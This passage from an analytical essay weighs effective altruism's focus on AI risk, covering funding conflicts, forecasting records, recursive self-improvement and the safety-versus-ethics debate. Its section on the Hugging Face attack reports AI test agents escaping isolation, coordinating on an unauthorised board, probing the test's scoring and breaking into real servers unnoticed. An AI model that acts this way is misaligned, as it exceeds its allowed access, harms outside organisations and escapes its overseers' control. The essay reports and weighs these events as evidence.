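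Transformer notes that Christiano, who later joined the American government's AI institute, is married to someone who was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving when the article appeared. People interviewed for the article generally thought the field handled such ties in good faith, but the ties at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The same applies to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

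### Did universities shut the field out?

Critics say AI safety researchers mostly talk to each other. Many of them live, work and socialise with the same few hundred people, including their funders, in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Alex Altair, who recently selected applicants for a research team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows. Language researchers in established computer science departments complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they do not read the older literature.

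A recent group of critics compared research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly works against its makers, to experiments in the 1970s in which psychologists taught apes sign language and read too much into the results. They feared that researchers who already expect scheming might make the same mistake with a model's odd behaviour. The critics took the danger seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

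The usual reply is that universities did not want the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when they are being recruited to a religion. Federal agencies showed little interest in funding the work. Universities also can't afford to train the largest models, and peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

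This is a good explanation of why the field began outside universities, and the case of the professor who feared for his funding supports it. It is a weaker reason for avoiding peer review. Russell's centre and Bostrom's institute were both at universities, and *Nature* published the study of models trained on insecure code. Researchers can also post a paper online before sending it to reviewers, as most machine learning researchers do. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. None of these reasons involves rejection by a university. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, so the original excuse is disappearing too.

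Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, provides some early evidence on how often anyone checks the results. None of the ten alignment papers examined cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. The sample is so small that the true share citing an independent check could be as high as 28%, and one person did all the coding. Navaie is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. The measure is also strict, because a new paper usually appears before anyone has had time to repeat its experiment. A more informative study would count how many of the field's best-known results somebody had tried to repeat after three years, and do the same for the rest of machine learning.

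Peer review would not solve every problem either, because outside reviewers can't correct a paper that a company never releases. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff checks research before publication, mostly for how it will look.

### The money from Anthropic

The field may soon have far more money than it has ever had. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that share is worth $112 billion at that valuation, according to the AP report carried by WFTV. That is about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes in its history.

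Staff may also give large sums. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that roughly half of Anthropic's employees take part in donation matching, and that an early scheme added three dollars for each dollar an employee donated. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund that will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns.

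None of this money is available yet. Many of the company's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The value of the founders' pledge also depends on the share price. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion, a third of the November figure. It could fall as quickly as it rose. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the AP that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes.

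It is also unclear how much would go to AI safety. At least one co-founder plans to donate to a US government savings scheme for children. The benefit fund may help workers whose jobs AI changes. Peter Singer hopes for large gifts to fight extreme poverty, and animal charities have begun approaching donors' advisers. Still, many of the donors know effective altruism well. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

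If the founders gave AI safety 1% of their pledge each year, the field would receive about $1.1 billion, roughly ten times Coefficient Giving's recent rate and about $1 million for every person in McAleese's 2025 estimate. It would take the field some time to hire and train enough good researchers to spend that money sensibly. More donors would give a rejected researcher more places to apply, which might make the field less uniform. But if most of the donors had worked at the same company, they might favor the same ideas.

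Donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic might also avoid funding criticism of the company. According to Transformer, groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, are unlikely to receive much. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who now works there and led the policy's latest revision, has noted that its employees could become major donors to the charities best placed to do these reviews. Even if such a charity owned no Anthropic shares, a damaging report could reduce its donors' wealth and their willingness to give again. Donors could ease that pressure by providing several years of funding up front, before anyone knows what the reviewers will find.

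## Are the forecasts behind the priorities reliable?

Effective altruists who rank AI above malaria usually rely on three predictions: that AI will advance fast, that it will come to improve itself in an accelerating loop, and that it may escape human control with catastrophic results. Someone can expect fast progress and still think that people will remain in charge of AI, but people often treat evidence for the first prediction as evidence for the other two. There is a fair number of past forecasts to check on speed, but only a few months of data on self-improvement, mostly from one company, and no record on catastrophe.

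### Forecasts of speed

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts and argued over them from June to October. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

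| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better, but even they thought each of these results unlikely. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply too cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend.

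A later panel made a similar mistake about AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well the best model would do in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially. But one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means solving five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. The error is in the same direction as in the tournament, but five problems are too few to show how large it is.

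The forecasters who expected the fastest progress made the opposite mistake. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, included many checkable predictions, and early the next year they graded the first batch. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The estimate is 58% to 66% when each category of prediction counts equally, but when each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The forecasters consider the lower range more informative.

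The AI Futures Project also admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It had not yet seen a METR experiment, published that July, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

AI has therefore advanced faster than most forecasters expected and more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. If progress continued at 65 percent of that scenario's pace, the scenario's final leap from automated programming to superintelligence would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. But that leap depends on the second prediction, and a good record of forecasting test scores is weak evidence for that prediction.

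### Would better AI keep making better AI?

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that if a machine surpassed people at every intellectual task, it would surpass them at designing machines too. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out a more careful version, which assumes that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

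To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose that a single number can measure capability and that the first such machine is 10% more capable than people. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, the twenty-fifth will be about 11 times as capable as people. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, no generation will be more than about 21% more capable than people. Machines improve themselves in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion.

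In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", Thorstad argued that defenders of the hypothesis had given too little reason to expect the first case. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. By one well-known estimate, maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The slowest part of the process can also hold up progress, and chips are approaching physical limits. In tasks such as chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. Thorstad thought that such an ambitious claim needed much stronger evidence than Chalmers or Bostrom had offered.

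A defender of the forecasts can reply that chips kept improving exponentially because the number of researchers grew. If AI could do the research, companies could add researchers by copying software, far faster than universities can train people. Whether this would outweigh the growing difficulty of research depends on the size of each effect.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model it with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. Suppose, using invented figures, that making AI 1% better raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes AI 0.8% better. The product of the two is 0.4, so an improvement of 1% leads to another of 0.4%, then one of 0.16%, and so on. The total improvement, in percent, is:

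1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

The loop makes progress two-thirds faster, but each round adds less than the last. If the product were above 1, each round would add more, and the acceleration would sustain itself. From a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues judge that today's loops are too weak to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI might improve at tests of AI research without improving at the wider range of work that people pay for.

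Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. The share of work that AI leads also does not measure how fast research progresses. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, projects would take 74% as long, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that it does not lead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that useful help with research is not yet evidence of a reliable, sustained process that runs with little human direction.

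In a 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR later estimated that the company was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, close to a doubling, but outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up AI caused. Even if AI caused all of it, the loop need not be self-sustaining, because in the simple example above, a product of a little under a half would be enough to make progress 1.9 times as fast. A speed-up that kept growing while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed about the same would be a better sign of an explosion.

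### The attack on Hugging Face

Until 2026, most evidence about AI escaping control came from artificial tests. That July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment its researchers believed was isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into the real servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers did not know this was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

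OpenAI and METR published reports in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

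This is strong evidence for some of AI safety researchers' predictions. The agents pursued a goal by means nobody had approved, and they worked together in large numbers. They did not need to hate people or want power to do this. Their developer took about a week to find out.

Extinction would require much more. An AI would have to keep operating while its makers and governments tried to stop it, pursue some aim that mattered beyond a test, and gain the means to kill people everywhere. OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew about them, and breaking into servers is not evidence that an AI could defeat an army or make a weapon. The agents were also being tested on hacking, so they had a reason to hack and the skills to do it.

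The more surprising the attack would have been if AI were going to stay under control, the more it should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone put that chance at 2%, and thought an incident like this was 80% likely if AI was heading for catastrophe and 40% likely if it was not. After the attack, their estimate should rise to about 4%. Someone who thought careless testing would cause such incidents either way should hardly change their estimate.

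Some people closest to the subject have become much more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano had said publicly that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His opinion deserves weight because he has worked on the problem for a decade, but it is still a judgment about steps that nobody has observed.

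### AI as a normal technology

The fullest case against expecting such a catastrophe is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, and they think it is a mistake to view it as a separate, superintelligent species. They don't use the word to mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

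Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products well. The last step is slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill, and for good reason. A widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however fast it improves on tests.

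They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. In their view, people are powerful mostly because of their tools and institutions, and AI will be one of those tools. They doubt that AI could greatly outperform trained people at tasks where chance and missing information limit everyone. In 2025 they predicted that it would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections. By September 2026 the best models were approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). This is consistent with the prediction, but a little more progress would refute it.

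Narayanan and Kapoor argue that alignment is only one of many safeguards against losing control of AI. Engineers already control unreliable systems by monitoring them, limiting their access and building in automatic shutdowns. The feared scenarios usually involve people giving great power to an AI that has never proved reliable in less important jobs, which few businesses would do. Safeguards outside the model can also help prevent misuse. A model cannot detect whether a polite email it writes is part of a fraud, but an email provider can filter out suspicious messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

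They therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty by gathering evidence, and to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. They think that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies would make matters worse by concentrating power and leaving everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. In a comparison quoted by Jotwell, a website of legal reviews, they say that people in the first Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

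Narayanan and Kapoor describe all this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. This limits the essay's force as an argument against effective altruists, many of whom also think a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone can accept the account as the most likely future and still want to guard against a 5% chance of something much worse.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve, and that people can control it adequately without aligning it. The Hugging Face attack partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because ordinary security, properly applied, might have stopped it. But it also supports the AI Futures Project, because the agents did their damage during a test, before any hospital or factory had adopted them. Slow adoption protects people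 from the products that businesses buy, but not from a system that escapes from its developer's computers.

### Estimates of catastrophe

After the attack, individual estimates of the risk, known in the field as P(doom), became news. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. It is often unclear what the numbers refer to. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's figure of 25% as the chance of extinction, but in 2025 he gave it as the chance that things would go "really, really badly".

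The table shows median estimates from the 2022 tournament and from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel of May and June 2026, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Both define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 alive.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
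|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe if AI advances slowly | Experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Catastrophe if AI advances rapidly | Experts, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

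In 2022 the AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Hadshar, writing with the institute, summarised their arguments. Those who gave low estimates said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because people would defend themselves and millions live in remote places, where an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Those who gave high estimates replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that people need, and that one successful attempt would be enough.

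Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much, despite four months of discussion and the offer of prizes. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would be able to prove them wrong for decades. The forecasters most worried about AI made extreme predictions about the distant future but not about the next few years. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The two groups searched for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds, but expected one of the best to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

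The results also depend on who takes part. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 2026 panel included different experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, less than half the AI experts' figure from 2022, even though AI had since advanced faster than expected.

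The wording of a question also affects the forecasts. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament questions with answers and their estimates of long-term risk. The tournament therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the experts are more likely to be right about extinction because they were closer on AI's speed. There is also a reason not to expect a correlation, since the chance of extinction from AI depends on whether very capable AI arrives, whether people then lose control of it, and whether it then kills everyone. A correct forecast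 of a mathematics score is relevant to the first of these but hardly to the other two.

Most of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts seems to come from disagreement about what very capable AI would do, rather than how soon it will arrive. After the tournament, some of them estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace all human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. With that shared assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

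The institute also scored people on how well they predicted other participants' answers. Those who did best gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction, 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. Superforecasters scored well, but mainly by predicting each other's answers, and they are a small group who often talk to one another.

### Can policy do without a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that no government should base policy on these numbers, and repeated the argument in 2026 in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers. There are no similar events for extinction by AI, and we can learn little from the disappearance of animal species or the effects of the Industrial Revolution about whether people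 could lose control of a superintelligence. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, though expressing them as numbers can make them look like measurements.

Ordinary scoring also can't show who is good at forecasting unlikely disasters. A standard rule squares the difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 0 if the event doesn't happen. If a disaster doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance loses 0.0001 of a point, and someone who gave it a 0.01% chance loses 0.00000001. Both scores are almost perfect, even though the first forecaster thought the disaster was a hundred times as likely as the second did.

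Their other objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a government that stops companies from releasing open models owes the people who lose out a justification they can examine, which a forecaster's intuition does not provide. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

The usual reply is that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, argues this in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A government that ignores the risk is acting as if it were low. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether two officials who both call a disaster "possible" mean one chance in ten or one in a million. This is a good argument for stating an estimate, but it does not make it accurate. An honest estimate would be a range, and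 the range from these panels is so wide that it can justify very different policies.

Smaller disasters may eventually help narrow it. In the 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. People will be able to check such forecasts. The institute has also started publishing AI models' forecasts of losses of many sizes because, as Harford notes, the smaller ones might help us judge the larger. The models put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 below 5%. But a person or model that predicts accidents well could still misjudge extinction, for the same reason that being right about speed proves little.

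Uncertainty in the forecasts matters most to effective altruists' priorities near the point where two causes do equal good. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what money can achieve implies that AI safety saves as many people now alive as bed nets do when the risk is about 0.3%. The tournament's AI experts put the risk ten times higher. The superforecasters put it at 0.38%, barely above the threshold, and placed more than nine-tenths of it after 2050, when many people alive today will have died of other causes. A donor who trusts the superforecasters and counts only people alive today would therefore probably choose bed nets.

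The superforecasters still thought AI deserved more money relative to other existential risks. The institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among those risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, and the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as a smaller but more underfunded danger. The answers date from 2022, before most of the recent growth in AI safety funding.

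## Does concern about extinction crowd out harms happening now?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament divided imaginary money among threats that could end humanity. The tournament did not cover software that discriminates, police use of facial recognition, or the low pay of people who prepare training data. Researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies such harms, say that donors and governments have also largely overlooked them when dividing real money and attention.

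### The charge

Timnit Gebru had studied these harms for years before she wrote about effective altruism. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Gebru later helped lead Google's ethical AI team, and lost her job in 2020 in a dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the harms of large language models. In her 2022 essay, she described effective altruists as an overwhelmingly white and male group that had gained "alarming levels of influence".

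In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause. Gebru and three co-authors of that paper replied on the website of her institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. *Time* had reported that January that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, says in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

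Critics add that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) explain how in *Views on AI aren't binary*. A warning that a product might destroy the world implies that the product is powerful, which attracts investors and staff. Executives can also call for rules on future systems while avoiding questions about privacy, copyright and pay today. Academics and charities may unintentionally help the companies in this way.

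The companies' behaviour only partly fits this account, since they may gain from the warnings and still resist rules meant to address those dangers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or huge financial damage. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Concern about extinction crowds out present harms only if it takes public attention, researchers, money or laws that those harms would otherwise have received. The evidence is different for each of these.

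### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

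Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Final experiment (4,800 people) |
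|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction without reliably making them less worried about anything else. In the final experiment, every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, but it narrowly missed significance, and the larger experiment a month later did not reproduce it.

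A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, treats this as proof that the charge "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and years of such news might affect them differently. It is also easier for one person to worry about two problems than for a legislature to find time for two laws. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

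Warnings of extinction may not hold enough public attention to crowd out other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise people for long because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. They say people become more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, those who want public support for controls on advanced AI have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

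### Researchers and money

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. They mapped co-authorship among the remaining 6,442. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field.

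If two groups of equal size chose partners at random, about half of the partnerships would be within a group, so 83.1% should be compared with roughly 50%. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields, and they conclude that contact between the fields depends on very few people. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the share was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, which also suggests a less complete division.

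Two fields can ignore each other while both grow, so their separation doesn't prove that one is displacing the other. The yearly number of papers in the sample rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Over the whole period, 2,959 papers used only ethics terms and 2,874 used only safety terms, so safety research had not overwhelmed ethics research at these conferences. (Roytburg and Miller left out papers that researchers only posted online, and much AI safety work appears only that way.) A study could get better evidence of displacement by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place on a safety training programme and counting how many went into ethics research and how many took jobs building AI.

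Foundations kept funding AI ethics after extinction became news. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021, then $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, a few months after the pause letter. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. They might have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction. But most AI safety grants came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare. If they had never heard of AI risk, those causes would probably have gained more than DAIR.

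Companies have put products ahead of work on both present harms and extinction risk. Microsoft dismissed the remaining members of one of its AI ethics teams in March 2023, and OpenAI dissolved its team working on how to control superintelligence in May 2024.

### What the laws cover

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that an inquiry by Britain's House of Lords found fears for human existence exaggerated and concluded that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The paper argues that the framing also neglects poorer countries. In Kenya, for instance, organised misinformation was doing damage before language models existed.

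The table compares the European Union's AI Act of 2024 with SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025 after the veto of SB 1047.

| Subject | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring, credit and public services | Requires checks on data, record-keeping and human oversight | Not covered |
| Surveillance | Bans building face databases by mass scraping, and most live facial recognition by police in public | Not covered |
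| Workers | Bans most software that reads employees' emotions | Protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers |
| Catastrophic risk | Makers of the largest models must assess and reduce it | The largest developers must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |

Most of the EU's AI Act addresses present harms. Its first draft, in 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those after ChatGPT appeared, and during the same negotiations they added bans on scraping images of faces and on using AI to infer employees' emotions. Public alarm about extinction was then at its height, so in this case it didn't stop legislators from adding rules against present harms.

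The timetable is less favourable to the defenders. The duties on the largest models began to apply in August 2025, but the EU has postponed those on hiring and credit to December 2027. Companies had lobbied for the delay, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow were not ready. These reasons are unrelated to extinction, so the delay does not show that concern about extinction displaced action on present harms.

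SB 53 seems to fit the charge better, because it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and excludes anything smaller. But California's civil rights regulator had separate rules against discrimination by hiring software, which took effect two days after Newsom signed SB 53. Two weeks after the signing, he vetoed a bill to stop employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss people, saying it was too broad. Critics could reasonably say he chose the law that placed fewer demands on ordinary employers. That choice is evidence of what business will tolerate, and he would probably have made it even if nobody had raised extinction.

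### Who gets to call their work "safety"?

The meaning of "safety" is part of the dispute, because governments create safety institutes and invite safety experts to advise them. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares SB 1047 with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Around the time of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether the danger is not also existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs. She used "existential" in a different sense from Bostrom's, but it was fair to ask whose safety counts.

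In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that AI safety is best defined as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. Many people in the field would agree when asked, but in practice they often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower view the Catastrophic Conception.

They judge a definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether it helps to reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception explains existing research poorly because most technical work uses present models and could apply to harms of any size. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in its training text. They argue that the definition is also poorly suited to reducing harm because it excludes people who know how AI causes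 harm in society. Under this definition, if two researchers ran the same experiment, only the one who claimed that it would help to control future systems would count as working on safety.

Someone worried about extinction might reply that a broader field would spend less on the worst danger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would have to compete on its merits and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect it would not come first, but they don't argue for this. An effective altruist could therefore accept the definition and go on funding the same projects. The definition would make more difference to conferences, advisory panels and companies, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini think should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

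Their definition also excludes some of AI ethics. Whether a government has the right to use software to decide on benefits at all is a question of legitimacy, which making the software more accurate would not settle. Compensating people whom AI has already harmed is more a matter of justice than of prevention.

Bristow and colleagues think that dividing the debate into two camps is a mistake. They point out that people also disagree about open-source models, whether intelligence can be measured, and how much control developers have over the course of AI, and that many hold combinations of views that fit neither camp. Bias will be a problem for decades, so "near-term" is a poor name for it, while uncontrolled AI may do serious harm within ten years. Their paper is also evidence of how bitter the dispute had become by 2024. They withheld some references and did not name the people who had commented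 on drafts because the subject was so sensitive.

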